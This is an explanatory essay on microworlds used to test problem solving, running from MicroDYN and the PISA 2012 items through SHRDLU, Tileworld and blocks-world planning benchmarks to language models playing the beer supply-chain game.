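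Greiff and Funke had 48 people work through 15 systems to find out which features make a system difficult. They scored each causal diagram from −1 (completely wrong) to 1 (completely right). The average fell from 0.75 for systems with two links to 0.60 for systems with four. It fell less, from 0.71 to 0.61, when systems had four inputs and four outputs instead of two of each. Links between two outputs were harder to find (average 0.60) than links from an input (about 0.70). Participants often mistook a link between outputs for a second direct effect of the input.

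Unlike the Tailorshop, these small systems let test builders predict roughly how hard a new item will be before anyone has tried it, and write another of the same difficulty with a different story. Test builders also know the right answer to every item, because they wrote a short equation and can solve it by hand.

### An air conditioner without instructions

In 2012 the OECD added a computer-based test of problem solving to PISA, and about 85,000 students in 44 countries and regions took it. Funke had presented minimal complex systems as the new idea for the interactive part in *Interactive Problem Solving within PISA 2012* (2011). The advantages he listed were five minutes per item, several independent items, and separate scores for different parts of the skill.

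In one published item, "Climate Control", the student has a new air conditioner with no instructions. The student has to discover how three sliders, labelled only as the top, central and bottom controls, affect temperature and humidity. The student moves the sliders, clicks a button to apply the settings, and reads the effects from two graphs. Another button resets everything. For the first question, the student has to show in a diagram which control affects which output. For the second, the student has to bring temperature and humidity to target levels in no more than four steps.

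Before the second question, the computer shows every student the correct diagram, so a student who failed to work out the controls can still show some skill in using them.

The log file for the first question records each click and its time, the position of the three sliders, the resulting temperature and humidity, and the current state of the diagram. Two students with the same wrong diagram may have very different records. One may have moved all three sliders at every step, while the other tested each slider separately and then misread a graph. A teacher would want to help them in different ways. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati analysed these files in 2015 and found that students who varied one slider at a time did better on this question and on the problem-solving test as a whole.

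To put students and items on a common scale, the OECD used a Rasch model. In this model, the chance that a student solves an item depends only on the gap between the student's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, δ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A student whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If the student's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent. An extended version of the formula handles items with partial credit. Because the model accounts for item difficulty, students can take different sets of items and still get comparable scores. The OECD then rescaled the scores so that the average across its member countries was 500 and the standard deviation was 100.

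The comparison is fair only if an item's difficulty, relative to the other items, is about the same in every country. An air conditioner may be more familiar to students in hot countries, for example, and a translated label may contain a hint missing from the original. Analysts therefore look for items that are unexpectedly easy or hard in one country. Vague names such as "top control" also help, since a student who has used an air conditioner at home still doesn't know what this one's top control does.

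A country's PISA score in problem solving measures more than skill with linear equations. The test also included problems that gave students all the information at the start, and problems about devices, such as a ticket machine, that work by different rules. The OECD has since proposed using items of this kind to test AI systems.

### Ticket machines and invented genes

Each button on a ticket machine moves it from one of a limited number of states to another, rather than turning a larger input into a larger output. Funke describes such devices mathematically as finite state automata, and MicroFIN is a test made of small automata. The player again explores a device and then has to bring it to a target state.

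A player has to explore an automaton differently, because the same button can have different effects in different states. Depending on the state, pressing "next" three times may scroll through a menu or produce the same error message three times. To understand the machine completely, a player has to learn what each button does in each state. With three states and two buttons, there are six combinations to check, though a player who notices that several parts of the machine work alike can skip some.

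The Genetics Lab is much closer to MicroDYN. Players find out how the genes of invented creatures affect their characteristics and then try to bring those characteristics to given values. Kretzschmar (2017) notes in *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough* that the two tests use the same kind of equations, reward the same strategy and have similar screens.

When researchers added automata to the original systems, they kept the abbreviation MCS but changed its meaning from "minimal" to "multiple" complex systems. Funke, who had helped develop the original approach, came to see this as a loss, because almost any task can be written as an automaton. Designers can see from linear equations how to make an item easier or harder, but the definition of an automaton gives them little guidance.

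### The "less is more" dispute

In *Sometimes less is more*, Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2015) compared the small systems directly with the Tailorshop. They gave 339 German university students MicroDYN, the Genetics Lab, two MicroFIN tasks, one run of the Tailorshop and a test of reasoning with figures, and asked for their school grades. The three small-system tests correlated more strongly with one another than with the Tailorshop. The team concluded from this and the results for grades that small systems are the more valid way to measure complex problem solving.

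Two replies appeared in January 2017, both from researchers who had helped develop some of the small tests. In *When Less Is Less*, Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017) objected that the study compared 28 small tasks with a single run of one large simulation. The original team answered in *Sometimes More is Too Much* (Greiff, Stadler and colleagues, 2017), counting 24 small tasks because they had used 12 Genetics Lab systems, not 16. The imbalance is large on either count. The team agreed that having only one large simulation was a limitation, but said that the Tailorshop was the only one they could readily run on modern computers.

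Funke and colleagues also call the main argument circular. If scores on three similar tests correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on a fourth, we can conclude that the fourth measures something a little different, but not which of the four measures complex problem solving.

In reply, the original team divided the correlation between tasks from two different tests by the correlation between tasks from the same test. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two tests are indistinguishable. The ratios were between 0.60 and 0.76 among the small-system tests, and between 0.24 and 0.45 for the Tailorshop with each of them. Taking reasoning into account hardly changed these results. The team also points out, correctly, that its prediction could have failed, since the Tailorshop might have correlated just as strongly with the other tests. The new figures are firmer evidence for the pattern,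 but the critics accept the pattern and dispute its interpretation, which correlations among these four tests cannot settle.

### Was the Tailorshop test fair?

Kretzschmar says that students could explore every small system before the scored run, but not the Tailorshop. According to the rejoinder, they did have an exploration phase for the Tailorshop, but the 2015 paper never stated this. Nobody disputes that students were asked what they had learned about each small system but not about the Tailorshop. Such questions can help students in the scored phase by making them think beforehand about how the parts are connected.

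Scoring one run is a harder problem. The team treated the Tailorshop's twelve months as if they were separate items. Funke and colleagues argue that this overstates the score's reliability and therefore understates its correlations with other measures. Their best evidence is that the Tailorshop score's correlation with reasoning was only 0.24 in this study, while two other studies that used similar statistical methods found 0.76 and 0.86.

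According to the rejoinder, the team scored the monthly changes in company value, as Danner and colleagues had recommended in a paper co-written by Funke and Holt. This is a fair point against those two critics, but it does not justify the score, because Danner's group found that the monthly changes fitted its model badly and used the trend score instead. A poor score is the most likely explanation for the very low correlation with reasoning. The 2015 study therefore provides little evidence of how well a properly scored Tailorshop would have done.

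The team also says that having players complete several runs of the Tailorshop is impractical, because each run takes an hour or more and players learn from the earlier ones. However, the Berlin students in the study by Süß and Kretzschmar completed two runs.

### School grades and reasoning

Once the researchers controlled for reasoning, MicroDYN scores correlated with science grades at 0.13 and Tailorshop scores at 0.12, and neither correlation was statistically significant. MicroFIN had the highest correlation, 0.22, though it had only two tasks. With 339 students, the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could easily be due to chance. Kretzschmar compared the average of the three small-system tests, 0.18, with the Tailorshop's 0.12 and found no significant difference.

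The 2015 paper itself reported that, "contrary to our expectations", none of the small-system tests significantly predicted science grades beyond reasoning, yet its summary still favoured them. The rejoinder defends this conclusion by arguing that if complex problem solving overlaps with reasoning, a better test of it will correlate more strongly with reasoning, and so will lose more predictive power when researchers control for reasoning.

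This is logically possible, but it makes the result useless as evidence for the small systems, because a test that measured only reasoning would lose even more. To tell a good test of problem solving from a second reasoning test, researchers need an outcome that the scores still predict after controlling for reasoning, and this study found little sign of one for the small systems.

The reasoning test used as a control was also narrow, with only figural puzzles. According to both replies, a broader intelligence test would have explained more of the results. The original team agrees, but notes that nobody knows whether a broader test would have reduced the small tests' advantage or weakened all four tests equally.

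### A test of one strategy?

Funke and colleagues suspect that MicroDYN scores are consistent mainly because its items are nearly alike. They cite a 2012 study by Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke, which found a correlation of 0.97, after removing measurement error, between how much players learned about the systems and how consistently they varied one thing at a time. The two scores are therefore practically the same measure. Funke and colleagues also cite a study in which a simple paper-and-pencil test of whether people knew the strategy of varying one thing at a time predicted their use of it in MicroDYN.

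The rejoinder argues that the same criticism would apply to the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests, which also look alike and follow a few rules of construction. Psychologists regard those puzzles as some of their best tests. The comparison shows that similar items are not a defect in themselves. But psychologists trust the puzzles because the scores predict so much outside the test, and MicroDYN scores need to do the same to justify that trust.

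The link with intelligence is strong. A 2015 meta-analysis by Stadler, Becker and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.58 between intelligence and success in small systems, compared with 0.34 for large, realistic ones. Part of the gap comes from measurement error in the large simulations. If one run of a large simulation has a reliability of 0.67, as the Tailorshop had across two different versions, removing the error would raise 0.34 to about 0.42, which still leaves most of the gap. Small systems probably require more pure reasoning than realistic ones, and less of everything else, such as knowledge of the subject.

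Whether a correlation of 0.58 with intelligence is desirable depends on what the test is for. If complex problem solving is part of fluid ability, as Kyllonen and colleagues would classify it under one of their definitions, a good test of it should correlate strongly with intelligence. But a test that overlaps this much with intelligence adds less information for a school or employer that already has an intelligence score.

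### What the scores predict

Most evidence on what MicroDYN predicts comes from schools. According to Schoppek and Fischer's summary, it typically explains about 5 per cent of the differences in grades beyond what figural reasoning explains. Greiff, Wüstenberg and Funke (2012), in *Dynamic Problem Solving*, found that only one part of the test, how well students had worked out the structure of the systems, predicted grades. How well they steered the systems did not. MicroDYN may predict grades partly because it rewards changing one factor while holding the others constant, which science teachers ask students to do in experiments.

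There is less evidence from workplaces. Funke and colleagues cite studies in which, after controlling for reasoning, scores on small systems were unrelated to the complexity of a person's job and correlated only 0.14 with days of training per year. The link with income was about as weak. For the Tailorshop, they cite correlations of 0.22 and 0.29 with supervisors' ratings. These figures come from different groups of workers and different measures of success, so they don't show that the Tailorshop is the better test, but they don't support the claim that smaller systems are better either.

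The best sign that MicroDYN measures more than figural reasoning comes from an experiment by Schoppek and Fischer. After they controlled for figural reasoning, MicroDYN and Dynamis2 still shared 15.4 per cent of their variance. People who are good at one tend to be good at the other, even though Dynamis2 runs in real time and is much less forgiving of mistakes. Both are small linear systems, however, and the evidence would be stronger if MicroDYN predicted success in a simulation with a different kind of structure.

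### What standardisation gained and removed

MicroDYN solved several problems that had troubled the older research for thirty years. Every item has a known solution, a player's mistakes on one item do not carry over to the next, and laboratories can compare results because they use systems of the same kind. The logs are easier to interpret than those of a simulated town, since there are only a few sensible ways to explore three sliders. These advantages are decisive for an international survey that needs thousands of comparable scores from tests lasting under an hour.

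The drawback is that the player faces a different kind of task. Funke (2014), in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms*, argues that people can understand a small system completely by experiment, but in a large one must rely on rules of thumb and what they already know. The Tailorshop has twelve settings and lasts twelve months, so a manager who changed one setting a month would spend the entire run finding out how the shop works. A good manager guesses from experience that higher wages make workers happier and acts on that guess. MicroDYN's designers chose labels that make such guesses useless.

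MicroDYN players also don't need to decide what to ignore, because there are only about six variables and all of them are on the screen. They have little need to set priorities, because the instructions give exact targets, and nothing that happens in one system has lasting consequences. Deciding what to ignore, setting priorities and dealing with lasting consequences were large parts of what the mayors of Lohhausen found difficult. Dörner and Funke, whose definition of complex problem solving excludes systems like MicroDYN's, suggest in *Complex Problem Solving* that "dynamic problem solving" would be a better name for what these systems require.

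Greiff and Funke conceded in 2009 that some loss of ecological validity was unavoidable. They had a reasonable defence, since people do spend a few minutes working out a thermostat or a ticket machine and then move on to something else. MicroDYN is quite realistic as a test of how someone deals with an unfamiliar device, but much less so as a test for the business consultant whom Greiff's team used as an example in 2015. A consultant cannot restructure a company by changing one thing at a time and resetting the company after each attempt.

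The narrowness matters most when a decision depends on the score. A company sells a MicroDYN-based test, COMPRO, for business use. An applicant could learn its main strategy from a friend in a few minutes, and would then do well without being any better at managing. In Greiff and Funke's study, people improved by less than half a standard deviation over 15 systems, but nobody had coached them. As of 2017, Funke and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether managers, consultants or political advisers do well on such systems.

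Despite their disagreements, the two sides want similar research next. Funke and colleagues recommend a varied set of complex tasks, and the original team calls for new large simulations without the old measurement problems. Time is less of an obstacle than before because the short form in *Assessing Complex Problem-Solving Skills in Under 20 Minutes* takes less than half as long as the usual set of MicroDYN systems, which would leave room for a larger simulation in the same session.

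## Blocks world and Tileworld, early microworlds for computer programs

AI researchers took up microworlds at about the same time as psychologists, but only later used them as tests. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, used "micro-world" for a simplified model that a person or a program thinks with. Their example is an engineer analysing a mechanical system. The engineer first assumes perfectly rigid bodies and no friction, and calculates that the system offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency. That can't be true, but an experienced engineer knows that such a result usually means the real system has a resonance nearby. The engineer then makes a second model with some damping, and trusts it only near that frequency.

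Both models are micro-worlds in this sense. Almost everything in them would be "literally false if asserted about the real world", yet an engineer can use them to decide where to look. Minsky and Papert thought that everyday thinking also depends on a stock of such models, and they planned to devote much of their MIT laboratory's effort to building a collection.

### SHRDLU and its blocks

The best-known microworld from MIT was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student, wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved these objects with a simulated robot arm and conversed about them in typed English.

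If a user asked for a big red block and a green one was on top of it, SHRDLU first found a free space for the green block. If the user said "grasp the pyramid" and there were three pyramids on the table, the program replied that it did not understand which one. It worked out what "it" and "one" referred to from the earlier conversation. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, it answered that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table. When the user told it to stack two pyramids anyway, it tried and failed.

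Much of this fluency came from the small size of the world. English words are ambiguous mainly because they could refer to so many things, and there were very few things on Winograd's table. Users could also add facts, such as that they owned the blue pyramid, and SHRDLU would then answer questions about who owned what. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, later pointed out that SHRDLU's only test of ownership was whether an object carried the label "owned", and that it had no information about buying, lending or stealing.

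### Could small worlds add up to a large one?

Minsky and Papert hoped to build many micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together". Each would be a small but complete problem solver, and its crude solutions would serve as first drafts for more sophisticated programs. They did not think this would be quick. They noted that a six-year-old understood ideas such as owning, giving, breaking and hurrying far better than any program of the time, and that the common sense needed to get to an airport could fill a small book.

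The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s that this kind of project would fail. He and his brother Stuart set out the objection to micro-worlds in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. A physicist can study a small system alone and later combine it with others, because the same laws govern the parts and the whole. The brothers argued that the worlds of business or the theatre make sense only to someone who already shares the ordinary human concerns behind them. These worlds are therefore "local elaborations" of a single everyday world, not separate parts that can be studied alone and later combined.

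Ownership illustrates the difficulty of combining micro-worlds. A programmer could write a micro-world of shopping in which people own what they have paid for, and another of birthday parties in which they own what someone has given them. Combining the two would not give a program enough information to determine whether a child may sell a present the next day, or why the giver might be hurt. The programmer could add a rule for that case, but the next case would need another. People seem to handle such cases using a background understanding that neither micro-world contains.

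The objection held up well as a forecast about hand-built micro-worlds. Researchers never combined them into anything like everyday understanding, and Winograd himself lost faith in the approach. Language models later acquired broad everyday knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text. But the brothers were objecting to micro-worlds as building blocks for intelligence. A researcher who only wants to compare two programs doesn't need to combine micro-worlds, though they do need some reason to think that the better program would also be better elsewhere.

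### Tileworld

By 1990 researchers had proposed many designs for agents that plan and act in a changing environment, but had few ways to tell which were better. Blocks world was little help because its blocks stay where the arm leaves them. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld, which keeps changing while the agent thinks.

Tileworld is a grid like a chessboard, with an agent, tiles, obstacles and holes. The tiles, obstacles and holes appear and disappear as the simulation runs. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and can push tiles but not obstacles. A hole covers one or more squares, and a tile pushed into one of these squares fills it and disappears. The agent earns the hole's points only when every square is full, so two tiles in a three-square hole earn nothing if the hole disappears before the agent adds a third.

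The experimenter controls Tileworld through a few parameters. Two of these are how fast new holes appear, which Pollack and Ringuette called dynamism, and how fast obstacles appear, known as hostility. Others set how much holes differ in value and difficulty, and whether a hole disappears suddenly or loses its value gradually. AI researchers can change one parameter and run the test again, with the agent still under time pressure.

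### When should an agent reconsider its plan?

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used Tileworld in their 1991 paper *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* to study how firmly an agent should stick to a plan. To simplify the task, they removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared. An agent's "effectiveness" was its score divided by the total value of all the holes that appeared during the run.

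They then varied how often the agent stopped to reconsider. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, a "cautious" agent reconsidered after every move, and others came in between. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long planning took and how fast the world's clock ran relative to the agent's, which determined how much could change while the agent was planning or moving.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose planning takes two clock ticks, each move takes one, and the agent sets off toward a hole 12 squares away.

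| Agent | Ticks needed to reach the hole | Moves wasted if the hole vanishes after three ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 14 | 11 |
| Plans every four moves | 18 | 3 |
| Plans before every move | 36 | 0 |

When holes in Tileworld last for hundreds of ticks, the agent that plans before every move spends most of its time confirming that nothing has changed, and takes more than twice as long to earn the same points as the agent that plans once. When holes last for only a few ticks, the agent that plans once keeps walking to holes that have already disappeared.

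Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents tended to overtake them when it changed fast. An experiment at only one speed could therefore have favored either policy. They also tried agents that kept to their plan unless they saw a relevant event, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These did better than bold agents that ignored such events, although in this world the agent could see every event without spending any time looking.

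### What does a result in a small world establish?

Steve Hanks, Pollack and Paul Cohen debated experiments of this kind in "Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures" (*AI Magazine*, vol. 14, no. 4, 1993). All three wanted AI to become more experimental, but they disagreed about how much anyone could learn from a world as simple as Tileworld.

Hanks didn't think the Tileworld agents were significant progress in themselves. In a passage that Cohen (1995) quotes at length in *Ecological Validity*, Hanks points out that such an agent has at most four actions to choose from, is automatically given complete and accurate information, never has to consider side effects, and pursues goals that are all alike and barely interact. Its planning method is workable only because of these simplifications. The experiment is therefore valuable only if it contributes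 to the design of a more interesting agent. To establish that, Hanks argues, the researcher must also show that the feature under study can be isolated from the rest of the world, and that what they learned about it will still be true without the simplifications.

Part of that argument is easy to make for Kinny and Georgeff's result. Whenever the world changes while an agent is thinking, checking a plan takes time, and not checking it risks following a plan that no longer fits. This is true outside a grid as well. But how fast the world must change before caution becomes worthwhile depends on how long planning takes, how far apart the holes are and how much the agent can see. A delivery robot that has to drive back to a corridor to find out whether a door is still open spends time getting information that the Tileworld agent got immediately.

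David Chapman, an AI researcher who had written programs that play video games, had a different complaint. In a position paper for a 1990 workshop at NASA, which Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991) included in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, he argued that toy worlds can be too hard because they are too simple. Events in the real world look random mostly because we know little about them, but they follow patterns that people and animals exploit. Simulated worlds are usually made unpredictable with a random number generator, which leaves an agent no patterns to exploit. A courier, for instance, can learn that parcels pile up on Monday mornings, but an agent can't learn where the next hole will open if the program places holes at random. If Chapman was right, a simple testbed can make a good design look bad as well as make a bad one look good, and researchers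 can't assume that a richer world will be harder.

Three other participants at the workshop, Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell, wanted to avoid relying on any single task. They proposed measuring a system by the variety of tasks in a domain that it could master in an acceptable time, including the time a human developer spent modifying it for each one. This score rewards generality, but it also depends on the developer's skill.

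Pollack and Cohen both defended controlled experiments. Pollack valued Tileworld for the same control over the environment that had drawn psychologists to microworlds. A researcher who finds a relationship in Tileworld can then look for it in richer systems. Cohen disputed the common view that AI programs are too complicated for experiments, pointing out that psychologists experiment on people, who are complicated too. An experimenter doesn't have to hold every factor constant, because random sampling turns most of them into noise.

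Cohen nevertheless took Hanks's worry seriously, and borrowed the psychologists' term ecological validity for it. He compared Hanks with the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who complained in 1976 about vision experiments that flash an image for a tiny fraction of a second, which hardly ever happens outside a laboratory. Cohen admitted that a well-designed experiment can be "utterly vacuous", and thought the best protection was to begin with a question that other researchers also want answered. That is sensible advice, but it only partly answers Hanks. A good question makes people care about the result, but it gives them no reason to expect the same result in another world until somebody runs the experiment there.

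Cohen's own group at the University of Massachusetts had built a richer microworld called Phoenix, which simulates forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. An agent called the fireboss sends bulldozers to cut lines of bare ground around a fire. The fire spreads according to the wind, terrain and vegetation, and it keeps spreading while the fireboss plans. The bulldozers sense only what is near them. In a paper in the workshop notes from Drummond and colleagues, David Hart and Cohen present Phoenix as a testbed for other planning researchers to share.

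Phoenix removes several of the simplifications on Hanks's list, and Kinny and Georgeff's result might change there. In Tileworld, an agent that gives up on a hole loses only the time it has spent. In Phoenix, a half-finished fire line stops nothing, so a fireboss that changes plans often could leave many useless lines in the forest, even in a fast-moving fire. But a bulldozer crew that sticks to its orders after the wind turns may be caught in the flames. The best policy could well be different where unfinished work is worthless and mistakes are permanent, and it might not depend on the speed of the world.

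### Testing language models with blocks

Researchers returned to blocks world in the 2020s to test whether language models can plan. A typical problem has three blocks. C is on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A planner that removes C and immediately puts A on B achieves half the goal, but then has to take A off again to move B. The shortest plan has six steps.

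Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University put hundreds of such problems into a test called PlanBench. They also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words.

| Step | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
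| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so both versions are equally easy for it. A solver that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks loses that help in the disguised version. MicroDYN's designers gave their inputs neutral names for much the same reason, but the disguised version uses words such as "attack" and "feast", whose ordinary meanings could mislead a solver.

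In early tests in 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems, most of which involved only four or five blocks, and under 5 per cent of the disguised ones. The researchers also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 produced a plan that worked. GPT-4's much lower score when the names were changed suggested that it was mostly recalling familiar patterns rather than working out the consequences of each move. Kambhampati's group concluded that language models could not plan on their own.

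In 2024 the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. When the researchers replaced the misleading words with random strings of letters, the score fell to 37.3 per cent. The change should have raised the score if the distracting meanings of words like "feast" were the problem. One possible reason it didn't is that the disguised version had been public for some time, so its vocabulary may have appeared in the training data. o1-preview solved about 24 per cent of ordinary problems with six to twenty blocks.

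A year later the gap had narrowed considerably. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested models on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered its score, but by less than earlier studies had found for older models. Models released in 2026 are stronger still, so these results are better read as a minimum for what current models can do, and the 2023 scores are now a poor guide to their ability. The small problems with undisguised names are no longer useful for comparing leading models, since o1-preview already solved nearly all of them in 2024.

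Even a perfect score on PlanBench's basic test doesn't measure most of what Tileworld was built to study. The model writes out the whole plan at once, for a static world, and a program checks it afterwards. Blocks never fall and goals never disappear during the test, so the model never has to decide whether to continue with its plan.

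## The beer game, a supply-chain test taken by people and by AI agents

The beer game is a simulated supply chain in which four players each run one firm. Jay Forrester developed it at MIT in the late 1950s to teach management students, and tens of thousands of people have played it since, from high school pupils to chief executives. Language models now play it too, and unlike in PlanBench, they have to make new decisions every week while dealing with the results of their earlier ones.

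The firms are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews the beer. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order or brew. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a firm pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes its customer. The players try to keep the team's total cost as low as possible, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

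### A small rise in demand

At the start, every firm has 12 cases in stock, and four cases a week move through each stage. From week 5 until the end, customers buy eight cases a week. Suppose each of the four players orders what their own customer has just ordered, plus half the difference between 12 cases and their current stock, rounded up. Cases they owe count as negative stock.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
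|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 13 | 26 | 31 | 25 |

In week 5 the retailer receives four cases, sells eight and has eight left, so it orders 8 + 2 = 10. The wholesaler sees that order a week later, ships ten cases, has six left and orders 10 + 3 = 13. The distributor then orders 18, and the factory brews 25. The factory is now brewing 21 more cases a week than before, although customers are buying only four more.

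Some of this growth is unavoidable, as Sterman (2015) explains in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*. Stock falls while a firm waits for larger deliveries, so the firm has to order more than it sells for a while to refill its shelves. Over the three weeks ending with week 7, the retailer's stock drops from 12 cases to zero. The retailer orders 36 cases in that time, none of which have arrived yet. If the wholesaler could ship them all on time, they would cover sales of 24 cases over the next three weeks and bring the stock back to 12.

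From week 8, the retailer needs to order only eight cases a week. But a retailer following the rule considers only the two cases on the shelf and orders 13. The other players make the same mistake with larger numbers. Weeks later the surplus beer arrives, everyone's stock climbs far above 12 cases, and orders collapse. Managers call the way these swings grow along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

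### What Sterman's players did

John Sterman's experiment with the game is the best known. His *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, draws on 48 games that students and business executives played over four years. Players kept their records by hand, and Sterman discarded every game with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have somewhat higher costs, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than average. Each player bet a dollar, and the team with the lowest cost took the pot. Sterman told players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, to keep them from running down their stock near the end.

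The average team's costs were $2,028. Sterman could not calculate the lowest possible cost, so he used a computer to find the best version of a simple ordering rule that used only the information available to players each week. With that rule, costs were $204. The true minimum may be lower, but the rule had an advantage over the players because Sterman tuned it on the same pattern of demand they faced.

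The rule has the following form, where an order can never be less than zero:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on the way)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 0 ignores each order until it arrives. The rule in the table has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0. Sterman estimated α and β for each player from their orders. The fitted rules explained 71 per cent of the variation in orders. The average β was 0.34, while the best version of the rule had a β of 1.

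One factory manager ordered enough each week to close about two-thirds of the gap between desired and actual stock, ignoring all the beer already on order. Because beer took three weeks to brew, this player ordered nearly the same missing cases three times. The player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. Another factory manager, whose distributor's orders varied even more, counted everything on order and smoothed out the swings. Players in the same position in the chain could therefore make the swings larger or smaller.

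Few players recognised their own part in this. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a fall, but demand had risen once and stayed at the new level. A player who believes demand rose and fell will try to forecast it better next time, which does little good if the real problem is forgetting orders they have already placed.

Berndt Brehmer, who with Dörner had made the standard case for microworlds, found a similar weakness in experiments with a simulated forest fire. One player acts as fire chief, sends units to different parts of the forest and receives their reports while the fire spreads. When Brehmer and Robert Allard delayed the reports in a 1991 study, players did much worse. They could have compensated by letting the units act on their own observations, but they rarely did. In the beer game, a player's stock count is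 always up to date, but orders take time to have an effect. In Brehmer's experiment the information was old, so a chief might send units to where the fire had been. People handled both kinds of delay badly, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to managing stock.

How well the game predicts what managers do at work is less clear. Real supply chains show the same pattern. In the United States, for example, the production of materials swings more than the production of consumer goods. But this could have causes that the game leaves out, such as bulk discounts or firms exaggerating their orders during a shortage. Sterman doubted that individual managers forget what they have on order. He thought the more likely problem in real markets was that each firm doesn't know what its competitors have ordered or started to build.

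### Language models play the game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a separate copy of a language model in charge of each firm. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of 11 student teams at Georgia Tech, which averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. They excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was $208,920.

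The table shows the AI teams' average cost in dollars, first with no help and then with one change at a time. In the second column, all four agents learn what customers bought that week. In the third, each agent has a limited budget. In the last, the prompt asks the agent to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs.

| Model | No help | Shared demand | Budget limit | Reworded goal |
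|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,758 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 1,236 |

The Qwen model is very small, with three or four billion parameters. Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B in their table of results. With both shared demand and a budget limit, the model's cost fell to $652, which gives their headline figure of an 80 per cent saving compared with people.

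That comparison favours the AI teams, because the classic rules hide customer demand from three of the four players and set no budget limits. In a later set of runs, the budget limit was twice the total customer demand, which a real firm could not know in advance. The unaided results are the fairer comparison, with savings of 77 per cent for Qwen and about a third for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

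The student teams' average is also a poor guide to how a typical team did. Their costs ranged from about $700 to $8,800, and four bad games account for three-quarters of the total. The median team spent $1,735. Seven of the 11 teams did better than GPT-5 mini's unaided average, and only one did better than Qwen's. There is therefore good evidence that Qwen can outplay most student teams, but GPT-5 mini's advantage over the student average depends on a few very costly human games.

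Neither group came close to the best possible play. Sterman's tuned rule led to costs of $204 over about 36 weeks, less than a third of Qwen's costs over 20 weeks. The two versions of the game may differ in details, and the rule was tuned to the demand pattern, but a gap this large suggests a lot of room for improvement.

### The same game, thirty times

Long and colleagues also measured how much each model's results varied across runs of the same game. GPT-5 mini's cost over 25 weeks averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in its worst run. The standard deviation was 45 per cent of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 26 per cent for Qwen. A company that tested GPT-5 mini only once could easily misjudge its performance badly.

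The variation between runs grew along the chain, much as swings in orders do. The retailer's orders were nearly the same from run to run, while the factory's differed widely. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents must have caused the swings. Having each agent use its most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts did not help, although this should have removed much of the variation if it came mainly from unlucky individual answers. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable way of managing stock.

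Training Qwen on games with random demand helped more. In tests on the standard demand pattern, its average cost over 25 weeks fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. In this version, one model learned from all four positions. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone left the chain worse off than no training.

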